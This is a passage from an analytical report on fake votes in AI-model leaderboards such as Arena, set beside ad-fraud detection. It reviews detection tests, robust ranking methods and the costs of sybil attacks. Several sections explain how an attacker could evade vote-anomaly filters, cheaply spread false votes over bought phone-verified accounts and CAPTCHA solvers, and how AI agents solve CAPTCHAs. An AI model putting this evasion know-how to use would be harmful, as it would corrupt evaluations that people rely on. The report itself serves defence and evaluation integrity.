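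Integral Ad Science replied that it had classified HTTP Archive as general invalid traffic. It had classified URLScan's ad views as general or sophisticated invalid traffic, or as "reduced value inventory", a category for traffic that may not serve the advertiser's interests. To avoid flagging real people, it confirms fraud only after the number of suspicious views passes a threshold. It argued that outsiders can't work out its final decisions from the tool's answers.

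That explanation is plausible, and both sides could be right if the tool called a visitor valid at first and the company corrected the record later. But the company gave no percentages, so outsiders can't tell how often it did so. Its third category also isn't the same as invalid traffic, so it may have classified some URLScan views without removing them from the count. And the correction would come too late for a publisher that uses the tool to decide whether to show an ad.

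### DoubleVerify's lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in 2025 for defamation and false advertising, among other claims. It argued that the report ignored later filtering and so implied that customers regularly paid for ads shown to bots. Adalytics said it had examined only filtering before the sale and had never stated or implied that DoubleVerify's customers were billed for specific ads. On 27 April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland let most of the case proceed.

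The ruling doesn't settle whose account of the filters is correct, because the judge had to accept DoubleVerify's factual allegations as true at this stage, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. To win its false advertising claim, DoubleVerify will have to present evidence that Adalytics published the report to promote its own products. The judge dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships, but DoubleVerify may revise and refile it.

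A legal blog post, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, notes that DoubleVerify did not allege that most of the disputed statements were literally false. DoubleVerify acknowledged in its complaint that its early filter lets through about 1% of general invalid traffic. Its defamation claim depends mainly on what the disputed report implied about charges to customers. According to the post, DoubleVerify's later filtering removes standard bot views from the billable count, but for malicious traffic the company notifies customers, who then have to seek refunds from the publisher.

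No decision on the disputed facts had been reported by early December 2026. The audience-measurement company Nielsen agreed to buy DoubleVerify in August, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen To Buy DoubleVerify For $2.15B* (2026), and afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026) reported in December that the purchase was complete.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

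The tests with known fake visitors produced detection rates from 3% to 100%:

| Fake visitors | Filter | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bots built by Marciel and colleagues, 20 views a day | YouTube, public counter | 93% |
| The same type of bot | YouTube, paid counter | 18% |
| The same type of bot | Dailymotion, public counter | 3% |
| The same type of bot | Dailymotion, paid counter | 28% |
| Botnet visits bought by Dhar | Integral Ad Science | 17% |
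| Visits bought by Venugopalan and colleagues | DataDome | 55% |
| The same visits | BotD | 47% |
| URLScan, in Adalytics' data | Integral Ad Science publisher tool | 23% |
| HTTP Archive, in the same data | Integral Ad Science publisher tool | 83–84% |
| 43 of Adalytics' examples | DoubleVerify, after the ad appeared | 100% |

Averaging these figures or using them to rank the companies would be a mistake, because the tests used different bots and the filters made their decisions at different times. Venugopalan and colleagues found that one filter could catch nearly all of one seller's bots and almost none of another's. A company that catches 23% of bots immediately might catch far more by the end of the month, as YouTube did when it refunded some of the researchers' charges.

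The low figures are still informative, because several come from the kind of traffic that dishonest publishers buy. The purchases in 2023 are the best evidence, because the sample was large, the researchers knew that every visit was fake, and they had no stake in either detection service. About half the requests got past each service. But neither service was an advertising network's own filter, and the researchers recorded each decision as the visit happened, so we can't tell from the result how many of the visits an advertiser would eventually have paid for.

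None of the tests measured what share of all fake ad traffic the industry catches. Measuring that would require a representative sample of fraud, including types nobody has discovered. Google can test its filters with Camelot, a system that imitates click fraud, but Dave and colleagues note that Camelot covers only known methods.

### Published rates of invalid traffic

Published figures for invalid traffic range from below 1% to almost half. DoubleVerify puts declared bots and known data centres at well below 1% of the ads sold through automated auctions. The Association of National Advertisers, a US trade group, wrote in 2022 that bots made up nearly 18% of internet traffic in the marketing industry, according to Adalytics. Marciel and colleagues cite the same association's 2014 estimate that 23% of video ad views were fraudulent. Venugopalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 49.6% for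 web traffic in general.

Much of the gap comes from counting different things. DoubleVerify's figure leaves out sophisticated fraud, the type its filters are most likely to miss. The figure of nearly half includes search engines' crawlers and other useful bots, many of which never cause anyone to pay for an ad. Adalytics quotes Juniper Research's estimate that advertising fraud would cost $100 billion a year by 2023. DoubleVerify objected to that comparison with good reason, because Adalytics's own study was about harmless crawlers.

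The reported rate of fake traffic also depends on the stage at which a company counts it. Suppose a website has 1,000 visits, 280 of them by bots. It blocks 250 of the bots and shows one ad to each of the other 750 visitors. Bots then see 30 of the 750 ads, or 4%. A detection company identifies 24 of them and reports a rate of 3.2%. After it removes those 24, six of the remaining 726 ads, or 0.8%, were shown to bots. The same website could have a rate of 28%, 4%, 3.2% or 0.8%, and only the 3.2% is based directly on what the detection company found. If the company's filter caught all 30, its published rate would rise to 4%, although the amount of fraud hadn't changed.

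The 28% in this example is realistic for some publishers. The Arena Group, a media company unrelated to the AI leaderboard, told Adalytics that bots usually made 25% to 30% of the visits to its sites and sometimes more than 40%. The company doesn't show ads to bots that identify themselves, so bots should account for a much smaller share of its ad views than of its visits.

The samples also differ. Advertisers who pay for fraud detection probably choose the websites they advertise on more carefully, which would lower the rates that detection companies see. Averages can also hide high rates for individual advertisers. In a study of 49 advertisers that the Association of National Advertisers published in 2017, one advertiser had reportedly shown 37% of an online campaign to bots.

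Commercial interests affect which figures companies publish. A detection company can attract customers with a high fraud rate for the whole market and keep them with a low rate for its own clients. DoubleVerify published its figure of less than 1% while defending its product, and Adalytics sells a competing service to advertisers who worry that their current one doesn't work. Advertisers have a better case for refunds if people believe that fraud is common. It is therefore important to check what each figure counts and who collected the data, although these interests don't make any of the figures false.

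## Can false votes be recognised from the voting record?

A vote gives an operator more information than a click on an advertisement, because the operator can compare the voter's preference with other people's. Someone who keeps choosing the model that most people reject looks suspicious. The operator can then ignore that person's votes, ignore only the surprising ones, or use a ranking method that limits each person's influence. Researchers have tried all three defences, mostly on simulated votes, and an attacker who knows about them can get around most of them.

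### Arena's first test

Chiang and colleagues published a test for unusual voters in 2024. For each vote, they looked up earlier votes on the same two models and calculated how common the user's choice was. If 80% of earlier voters preferred A to B, a vote for B gets a value of about 0.2. One such vote means little, since one voter in five makes the same choice, so the test combines the values into a total:

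M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Here p₁ to pⱼ are the values for a user's first j votes. Each vote for B adds about 3.2 to the total, and the test flags the user if the total passes a threshold that rises with the number of votes. In the test with the clearest results, Chiang and colleagues set the threshold so that an honest user should have at most a 10% chance of being flagged. At that setting, the test would flag a user only after 15 such votes in a row. The test checks the total at five random points in the first 100 votes, so a cheat can't plan around the checks.

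Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They had picked out 25 by hand as anomalous because their prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. The other 25 had cast at least 50 votes each and seemed normal. The test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one of the normal ones, a detection rate of 52% and a false-positive rate of 4%. Chiang and colleagues describe the method as reaching "90% true positive", but that figure matches the share of flags that were correct (13 of 14), not the share of anomalous users caught.

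With so few users, the true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%, and the false-positive rate could be as high as 20%. The anomalous users also seem to have been careless or automated, with no sign that they wanted to promote a particular model. The anomalous users the test missed behaved normally some of the time, as a sensible attacker would.

The published formula also misses some unusual votes. It lists each pair of models in a fixed order, and a vote for the first model always gets a value of 1, which adds nothing to the total, even if nearly everyone else preferred the second. Testing in both directions would fix this. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for answers based on scientific literature, uses the same formula.

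### False alarms when cheats are rare

Thirteen of the 14 flags were correct partly because half the users in the trial were anomalous. On a real site, false voters are probably a small minority, so even a much better test would wrongly flag many genuine users.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 voters are false, and that a test has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It would flag 90 false voters and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 48% of the flagged voters would be false. With the rates from Arena's trial, it would flag 52 false voters and 396 honest ones, and about 12% of the flagged voters would be false.

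At those odds, banning everyone the test flagged would remove more honest people than cheats. Leaving out flagged users' votes without telling them does less harm. In the first example, the site would lose the votes of 1% of its honest users, which would hardly matter if they were a random 1%.

A second test helps if it uses different evidence, such as how someone opened an account. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were unrelated, 81 false voters and about one honest voter would fail both. A second test of the same votes would help much less, because an honest person with unusual preferences would tend to fail both.

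### Comparing a voter with ordinary users

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a different test. The operator uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to make each choice, then multiplies the probabilities of all the choices one user made. The operator does the same for many simulated honest users. If fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a record as unlikely as the real user's, the test flags that user.

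False votes can be recognised quickly when the models are far apart in quality. If a user votes in 20 battles where ordinary people choose the stronger model 80% of the time, an honest user should pick the weaker model about four times. A test that flags anyone who picks it nine or more times would catch about three-quarters of people who click at random.

Checking how often a voter picks the weaker model works badly when the models are close. With a 20-point rating gap, like the one between first and fifth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, honest users choose the weaker model 47.1% of the time and random clickers choose it 50% of the time. The test would need about 1,600 votes from one person to have an even chance of telling the difference.

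In simulations, the test caught attackers who always voted for the target and chose at random in other battles, but it missed those who used the public ranking to decide their other votes. On a board with 129 models that appear equally often, these attackers cast a false vote in only one or two battles out of 100, and their other votes look ordinary.

An attacker who always chose the higher-ranked model would agree with the ranking more often than honest voters, who often prefer the lower-ranked one. The test flags only unlikely records, so it would miss this attacker too. An operator could add a check for voters who agree with the ranking too often, but an attacker could avoid it by choosing the lower-ranked model about as often as other voters do.

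### Publishing slightly wrong scores

The same paper suggests detecting these copyists by showing them an inaccurate ranking. The operator adds a random amount to each public score and keeps the true scores private. It then compares how probable a user's votes would be under ordinary preferences with how probable they would be if the user were following the altered scores. If the second probability is much higher, the user is probably copying. The operator could also show different scores to different users.

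In the simulations, larger alterations to the scores exposed more copyists but also moved models further from their true ranks. A rough calculation suggests that near the top of Arena's leaderboard, alterations large enough to disturb the ranking would still expose copyists very slowly. If the alterations were typically about 5 points, the top two models in November, which were 7 points apart, would appear in the wrong order about one time in six. Someone who voted in proportion to the altered scores would have to cast more than 20,000 votes before the odds that they were copying reached 100 to 1.

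To reach those odds within 100 votes, the operator would have to alter each score by about 75 points, more than twice the gap between first and fifteenth place. Few people would use a leaderboard that inaccurate. Altering only the scores of low-ranked models might be a reasonable compromise, since few readers care which model is 80th and an attacker would still encounter those models often.

### Suspending users and discarding surprises

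Min and colleagues tested several defences against their own simulated attacks. In the simplest attack, target-only voting, the attacker abstains whenever the target model is absent. One defence suspended any user who made the same choice in a set number of consecutive battles and discarded that user's next 200 votes. Even when the rule allowed 100 identical choices in a row, it removed about 80% of the attack's gain.

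The rule works because the target model rarely appears. With 129 equally common models, an attacker has about a 21% chance of going 100 battles without seeing it. Many honest visitors also read answers without voting, but they lose little if they can no longer vote. Fleisig and colleagues go further and recommend preventing people from viewing many comparisons without voting. That would make target-only voting harder, but it might also lead honest visitors to vote for anything just to continue.

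An attacker can get around the suspension rule by voting at random when the target is absent. Min and colleagues found that the 1% test catches both this behaviour and all-battle voting that uses the full voting record. But when the all-battle attacker with the full record cast about 20% of the votes as an ordinary user would, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%. All-battle voting that uses only published scores was hard to detect even without this change.

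The last defence filtered individual votes instead of users, so it would also apply to an attacker with many accounts. It discarded a vote if the losing model's expected win rate against the winner was above a set limit. With the strictest limit tested, 70%, all-battle voting still raised low-ranked models by 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without a filter.

A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a rating gap of about 147 points. The top fifteen models on Arena's text leaderboard were within 34 points of each other in November, so this filter would not discard any vote between them. It could limit attacks that use battles against much weaker models, but it couldn't stop someone from voting for the second-placed model in every battle against the first.

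The filter also distorts honest results. When two models are more than 147 points apart, it discards every win by the lower-rated one, so the remaining votes show the higher-rated model winning every time. If the operator recalculated the scores from those votes, the gap would grow, and the filter would then apply to more pairs. An underrated model would have trouble rising, because the filter would discard its wins over much higher-rated models.

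### Votes that all help the same model

Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking at which models benefit from a person's votes, even if each vote looks ordinary. Because votes also shift the scores of models outside the battle, an honest person's votes should sometimes help and sometimes hurt any one model. If every vote improves the same model's position, the voter may be trying to promote it.

This check looks for a long run of votes that all help one model, which is the pattern all-battle voting is designed to produce. If each honest vote has an even chance of helping a particular model, about one honest user in a million would cast 20 helpful votes in a row. But an operator would have to check every model. With 300 models, up to one honest user in 3,500 could have such a run for some model by chance, or nearly 30 users in 100,000. Requiring 30 votes in a row would make a false alarm very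 unlikely even among 100,000 users, but few visitors vote that often.

Fleisig and colleagues have not tested the check. They note that it may require users to log in, and that it would have trouble with attackers who spread their votes over a group or vote falsely only some of the time. Attackers could defeat the strictest version by occasionally casting a vote that hurts the model they want to promote. The operator could instead look for people whose votes help one model unusually often, but would then need more votes per person to reach the same confidence.

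### Honest people with unusual preferences

Most of these tests treat disagreement with other users as a warning sign, so they can flag honest minorities. Suppose most users choose the first model in each pair 70% of the time, while Hungarian speakers choose the second 70% of the time. If each person voted in 20 such battles, the 1% test would flag about 89% of the honest Hungarian speakers.

That example is extreme, because no group disagrees with the majority in every battle. But a model's standing can vary a lot between languages, as Fleisig and colleagues found when they added Hungarian and Croatian prompts. If an operator left out the flagged votes, models that are good at Hungarian would lose votes from the people best able to judge them. This problem arose in the audit of the Arabic speech leaderboard, where listeners who preferred Gulf dialects looked like a voting campaign.

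Careful voters can also look unusual. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students, serving as experts, to judge 160 battles and check the facts in the answers, which took three to five minutes per battle. Ordinary users agreed with each expert on 73% to 83% of battles, while the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A filter that favours agreement with the majority could therefore remove some of the most reliable voters.

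An operator could compare each voter only with others who use the same language or ask about the same subject. This would protect honest Hungarian speakers if the site had enough of their votes to establish what was normal. In a small group, an attacker might cast so many of the votes that the false ones would define what was normal, and the test would flag the honest users.

### Many accounts with a few votes each

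Testing individual users also fails when each casts only a few votes, which is normal on Arena. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 33,000 of Arena's early battles, collected from 13,000 network addresses. Only 42 users had at least 50 votes, and together they cast 4,321, about 13% of the total. The other 87% came from users with too few votes for most of these tests to work.

An attacker can hide false votes by spreading them over many accounts. Zhao and colleagues once observed a newly released model appearing in one battle out of five. At that rate, an attacker could cast 696 votes for the model in 3,500 battles. If the attacker spread those battles over 1,200 accounts, each account would take part in about three, roughly the number of votes an average visitor casts. About nine in ten accounts would cast at most one false vote, and no statistical test could distinguish them from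 honest users.

The fake votes may still be detectable as a group. Suppose a model normally wins half of its 1,000 battles a week, and the attacker adds all 696 votes in one week. The model's win rate jumps to about 71%, which chance could hardly explain. If the attacker instead spreads the votes over ten weeks, at about 70 a week, the win rate rises only to about 53%. On a board with 300 such models, about five would do that well by chance in any given week.

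Over the full ten weeks, the extra wins would be too many to be due to chance, but the published ranking might already have been wrong for some time. The operator also couldn't be sure that false votes caused the extra wins, because the mix of prompts might have changed or the developer might have improved the model. The method works worst for new models, which have no normal win rate to compare with and are the most affected by false votes.

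### Giving some voters less weight

Liu and colleagues don't have to decide whether each voter is honest. They estimate a reliability for each voter at the same time as the models' scores:

P(voter k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the models' scores, and θₖ is the voter's reliability. A high θₖ means the voter usually chooses the stronger model, zero means the choices are unrelated to the scores, and a negative value means the voter tends to choose the weaker model. The method gives reliable voters more influence and can remove voters whose θₖ is too low.

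In simulations on the 42 frequent voters, Liu and colleagues changed some people's votes to random choices, ties or the opposite of what they had chosen. A score combining the detection rate and the share of flags that were correct reached 90% to 95%. They never altered more than half the voters, because the method relies on most people being honest. If most were not, it could reverse the whole ranking.

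These false voters were easy to recognise because they were unreliable in every battle. Someone who copies the public ranking and lies about only one model would look highly reliable, so the method would give their false votes extra weight. Liu and colleagues also suggest that sites could reward people according to their estimated reliability, which would in effect reward them for agreeing with the existing ranking.

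### Limiting what one voter can do

A safer approach is to limit the influence of every voter, honest or not. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied systems in which each person scores only a few of many options. They required that adding or removing one voter change any option's score by at most a fixed amount, L. Ten false voters can then move a score by at most 10 × L, however extreme their ratings.

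Ordinary averages don't have this property, because one person can enter an enormous number. Medians resist extreme ratings when many people vote, but if only one person has rated an option, that person's rating is the median. Allouah and colleagues add a pull towards zero to the median, which matters less as more people vote. If L is one point and ten people give an option 100 points each, its score is only 10. The score reaches 100 once a hundred people have given the option that rating.

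On a leaderboard, this would protect new models from a few early false votes, but it would also delay recognition of a very good one. Allouah and colleagues suspect that no method with such a limit can always recover the majority's preferences when people rate only a few options each. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a full scoring system built on similar ideas, which the open-source platform Tournesol uses. The system first estimates how far to trust each user, partly from other users' recommendations, and weights their ratings accordingly.

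More simply, Arena could cap the number of votes it counts from each person. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, a cap of 50 would have affected at most 42 people and removed about 7% of the votes. This cap would be more effective against all-battle voting than against target-only voting. An attacker would need 400 accounts to cast 20,000 votes, but only 14 to cast the 696 that moved a model from second to first place in one simulation. The effectiveness of any cap depends on how well the site can stop one person from opening many accounts.

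### Ranking methods that tolerate organised cheating

Some methods are proven to work even if false voters cooperate. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) extended the Bradley-Terry model to a mix of faithful and adversarial voters. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) allowed false voters to do anything they liked, including planning their votes together with knowledge of the true scores, the ranking method and every honest vote.

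In Datar and colleagues' method, many people compare the same item with the same set of others. The method checks every combination of wins and losses in that set for voters whose answers are far from the typical pattern, and removes these outliers if there are more than honest variation should produce. Datar and colleagues proved that the error in the scores stays small as long as more than half the voters are honest and each comparison has enough votes.

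They also proved that no method can always work when at least half the voters are false. The false voters can vote exactly as honest people would if a different set of scores were true, and then nobody can tell from the votes which group is honest.

Arena would have trouble using this method because it requires the site to assign comparisons in advance and each person to make many of them. The method guarantees a limit on the overall error in the scores, but two nearly equal models could still be ranked in the wrong order. Datar and colleagues warn against removing every suspected voter, since this throws away useful votes on other comparisons. Their method leaves in false voters who have little effect on the scores.

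Operators could use the more recent vote-by-vote calculations by Oyarhoseini and colleagues to decide which votes to investigate first. The researchers' method can also choose new battles that reduce the uncertainty in a model's score, and it did so more efficiently than the sampling method Arena's founders had described. A site could use it to collect more data where a close result depends on only a few votes. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) estimates scores that are "robust" in the sense that they remain meaningful when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but this kind of robustness doesn't protect the scores from false votes.

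Fleisig and colleagues tested harmonic weighting against added models, and they also propose a version of Bradley-Terry that limits the influence of similar battles. It measures how alike the prompts and answers are, and each additional win in a group of similar battles has less effect than the one before. This could work even when every vote comes from a different account, because an attacker would have to win battles on many kinds of prompt to move a model far in the ranking. They haven't tested this version and warn that it may need a lot of computation. It would also reduce the influence of honest votes on subjects that many people ask about.

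## What does it cost to pass as many different people?

An attacker who spreads false votes thinly over many accounts can get past most tests for odd voting. A site can respond by making each extra account or vote more expensive. The most useful barriers add very little cost the first time a person meets them but a lot by the thousandth. For example, an honest visitor already has an email address and a phone, so signing in with them costs almost nothing, while an attacker may need thousands of them.

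### Adding up the bill

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

Cost = (N ÷ m, rounded up) × price per account + N × price per action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of interactions the attack needs, and m is the most one account can make before the site blocks it. The researchers put the cost of a classifier that recognises the target model at no more than $440, the price of collecting 50 answers to each of 200 prompts from each of 30 models. On a site with no defences, one account could cast every vote for free, so the classifier would be nearly the entire cost of the attack.

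The paper doesn't put a price on accounts or CAPTCHAs, but other research does. Suppose a site requires a phone number for each account and a CAPTCHA for each interaction. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, sellers charged an average of $0.26 to verify an account with a US phone number in the year to July 2025, and $4.93 with a Japanese one. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) found services that solved CAPTCHAs for about $1 per thousand. At that price, an attacker would pay $45 to solve them for the 45,000 interactions that moved a model from second to first place in simulation.

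| Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Total cost with US numbers | Total cost with Japanese numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | $497 | $707 |
| 100 | 450 | $602 | $2,704 |
| 10 | 4,500 | $1,655 | $22,670 |

The CAPTCHA price is old, but a price ten times as high would add only $405 to each total. The formula also leaves out some expenses, such as writing the software and renting network addresses, so the totals are probably too low. Even so, most of them are small compared with the $10,000 to $15,000 that an anonymous bettor reportedly made after claiming to have rigged Arena's ranking. A site that allowed 10 interactions per account would need accounts to cost about $2.11 each to raise the total to $10,000, or about $211 each if it allowed 1,000.

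Filters that discard suspicious votes also raise the cost. If a site silently dropped nine out of ten false votes, the attacker would need ten times as many interactions, and the $1,655 attack would cost about $12,600. But an attacker targeting a newly released model that appears in one out of five battles might need only 3,500 interactions. With US numbers and 10 interactions per account, that attack would cost about $535, most of it for the classifier.

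### A new prompt for every vote

The same paper proposes ignoring repeated prompts' votes or giving them less weight. An attacker using the paper's single-prompt classifiers would then need a new one for every interaction. At about $2.20 each, 45,000 classifiers would cost $99,000. In theory, this rule raises the attacker's cost more than any combination of phone checks and limits in the table.

Most of that protection disappears if the attacker has a general classifier like the one Min and colleagues built. They trained it in a few hours on two graphics processors, and in their simulations it still raised models' ranks when the attacker used new prompts. The training apparently took 100,000 answers, a third of the number that the $440 would buy, so they would cost about $150 at the same prices. The attacker would also need 45,000 different questions, which a language model can write cheaply.

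The general classifier makes more mistakes, so the attacker would probably need more interactions. But a developer who can look up its own model's answers, or has hidden a watermark in them, doesn't need a classifier. A rule against repeated prompts is still worth having because it stops the crudest scripts, but a site shouldn't count on it adding $99,000 to the cost of an attack.

### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs rely on tasks that are easier for people than for software, and few such tasks are left. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. People took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and got it right 50% to 84% of the time. Programs described in earlier research took under a second and got it right 99.8% of the time.

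General-purpose AI agents, which had no special training for the job, were less reliable in 2025. Roundtable, which sells bot detection, tested three on Google's picture puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) used a wider range of puzzles, and the best agent solved 40%, compared with 93% for people. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones are much more capable. Even a 60% success rate is enough if the site allows retries, since it gives a 94% chance of passing within three attempts.

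An attacker can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, through services like those Motoyama and colleagues studied. A solved CAPTCHA shows that a person solved it, but that person may be on another continent and may never see the two answers being voted on.

Puzzles also take up honest visitors' time. If each of the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard had required a 15-second puzzle, voters would have spent about 38,000 hours on them. OpenAI's help page *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* advises people who get a puzzle with every message to check whether they are using a VPN, which hides their network address, and then to try a private browser window. Privacy-minded users therefore see more puzzles than others, although they have done nothing wrong.

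A site can reduce this burden by testing only visitors who look suspicious. The software-development platform GitLab describes such a system in *Arkose Protect*. An outside service scores the risk of each new registration, and a risky one may have to pass up to three stages of identity verification. Ordinary users get in easily, while an attacker has to either pay for stronger evidence or make each account look low-risk. Imperfect detection is therefore still a problem, because any fake account with a low score avoids the extra checks.

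### Phone numbers

Many platforms confirm a new account by texting a code. The sellers that Cambridge tracks receive these codes on thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes Cambridge's index of their prices, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost from popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then sell the same number for smaller ones. They would therefore not need a new card for each fake voter if a voting site started asking for phone numbers. Prices varied by platform, from about $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp. The Cambridge researchers think WhatsApp and Telegram are expensive partly because other users can see which country a number comes from, so someone running a political campaign needs local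 numbers. Attackers have no reason to buy expensive numbers for a leaderboard that accepts voters from any country.

Quoted prices can be misleading because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers had to pay $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost $1.24 at the first success rate and at most $0.29 at the second. The 4,500 accounts in the earlier example would then cost about $5,600 at the first rate and at most about $1,300 at the second.

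The difference comes mostly from the kind of number. Businesses can buy thousands of virtual numbers cheaply, but these numbers often carry data that identifies their provider, and many platforms now reject them. A number on an ordinary carrier's SIM card is much harder to tell from a real customer's. A site that asks for phone numbers should therefore refuse virtual ones, although this will also exclude some honest users.

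Governments can raise the price for every platform at once. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, but it had not taken effect when the researchers published their prices. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from elsewhere. This limits how much one country can protect a global leaderboard, because an attacker can buy numbers from the cheapest country the site accepts. The site could refuse numbers from cheap countries, but that would mean refusing US and UK numbers, which are among the cheapest.

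### Checking the browser and the network

Some bot checks run without asking the visitor to do anything. Cloudflare supplied Arena's bot protection in January 2025, and its *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* lists some of the evidence one of its products uses, including the visitor's network address, the browser's description of itself, and a TLS fingerprint, which is a pattern in how a program sets up an encrypted connection. The fingerprint can reveal a script that identifies itself as Chrome but doesn't connect the way Chrome does.

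Cloudflare adds that it can't directly identify a person from these signals. That is good for privacy, but it means the check can recognise suspicious software but can't show whether ten ordinary-looking browsers belong to ten people. An AI agent that operates a real browser produces a real browser's fingerprint. Some sellers of phone verifications also route their customers' traffic through mobile networks, so it appears to come from ordinary phones.

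In the test with visits bought from 20 sellers, two commercial detection services each caught about half. If a site's check blocked half of an attacker's interactions and the rest counted, the attacker would need twice as many attempts, which is a modest obstacle at these prices. The check is still useful because it puts almost no burden on honest visitors, unless it mistakes them for bots.

### Limits on how much one person can do

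A limit per account makes every other barrier more effective, because it sets how many times the attacker has to pay. The paper behind the cost formula suggests basing the limit on past behaviour, for example the median number of prompts per user. In its data, the average person cast about 3.5 votes. With a lifetime limit of four interactions, an attacker would need 11,250 accounts for 45,000 interactions, which would cost about $2,900 with US numbers. The limit would also turn away the site's most committed users, who supply a large share of the votes.

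Most sites set hourly or daily limits instead, which mainly slow an attacker down. If each account is limited to 50 interactions a day, an attacker would need 900 accounts to make 45,000 interactions in one day, but only 30 accounts to make them over 30 days. The delay would matter to someone whose bet is about to settle, but hardly to a developer who can wait a month.

Arena (2026) limits how often a visitor can use each model and how often they can chat overall, partly to prevent automated use, but doesn't publish the numbers. In a June 2026 help page, Arena announced a daily limit for all users as part of a new system of usage credits. By August 2026, Arena was testing a version in which battles on the text and coding sites used no credits. This encourages people to vote and saves their credits for other uses, but it also means that the daily limit doesn't restrict the battles that determine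 those sites' rankings. Arena's other limits may still apply to battles.

### What Arena asks of a voter today

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) limits each person to one account at a time and prohibits false identities, automated access, bad-faith votes, and buying or selling votes. It also prohibits "excessive" votes without defining the word, although Arena tells visitors elsewhere that they can vote as often as they like. These rules give Arena grounds to close accounts, but it first has to identify the ones that break them.

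Arena may not require an account for voting. Its front page offers battles to visitors who haven't logged in and invites them to sign up to "unlock more". In a February 2026 help page, Arena suggests logging in as one thing to try when a prompt fails, so people can evidently send prompts without an account. Arena doesn't say whether it counts votes from logged-out visitors or gives those votes less weight.

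Whether votes without a login count fully matters more than the price of a phone number. If they do, an attacker can skip the accounts and pay only for new network addresses and browsers that look new. Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't mention any of the access controls that the company had or was adding in January 2025. The paper on the cost of attacks cited an older document for those controls, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which is now marked as out of date. The controls may well still be in place, since a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail, but outsiders can't estimate how much they would cost an attacker.

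Arena used to let people vote on videos that others had requested on the chat service Discord. Since moving its video leaderboards to its own site, it has accepted votes only from the person who wrote the prompt, so an attacker now has to submit a prompt for each vote. In January 2026 Arena also began removing duplicate votes from its image and video leaderboards.

### Why somebody has to vouch for voters

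A harder test alone won't stop one person from passing as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur considered a network whose members must decide, without a central authority, whether two identities belong to different participants. They can test whether each identity has some resource, such as computing power, but someone with ten times the ordinary amount can pass as ten participants.

The test also has to reach everyone at the same time. Otherwise, one participant can use the same resource to pass it repeatedly under different names. CAPTCHAs have this weakness, since a person who solves one every 15 seconds could qualify 240 accounts in an hour. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker with enough false members can use them to vouch for more.

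Douceur concluded that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, false ones are always possible except under unrealistic conditions, such as everyone having nearly equal resources and the network testing all identities at once. The result concerns whether false identities are possible, not what they cost, so it doesn't mean that every open site will be flooded with fake accounts. It does explain why sites rely on phone companies, email providers or governments to limit the number of identities. The protection is only as good as that organisation's own checks, and the gap between US and Japanese phone prices shows how much those vary.

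### Proof of personhood

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a credential that certifies only that its holder is a real person. A government or another trusted organisation would check each applicant and issue at most one credential to each. The holder could use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a valid credential, without revealing their name. Each site would see a different pseudonym, so sites couldn't combine their records to track the holder.

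A leaderboard could use this to recognise a returning voter and enforce a limit without learning who they are. If several organisations issued credentials, a person might get one from each, but that would give them five or ten identities at most, rather than thousands. This would be a stronger limit than a phone number provides and would require less personal information than a passport check.

World, formerly Worldcoin, already runs a large system of this kind. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes, turns the iris pattern into a code, and checks that nobody has registered the same iris before. Sam Altman co-founded both World and OpenAI, so the operators of a leaderboard that ranks OpenAI's models might hesitate to rely on World, or would at least want to accept other credentials too.

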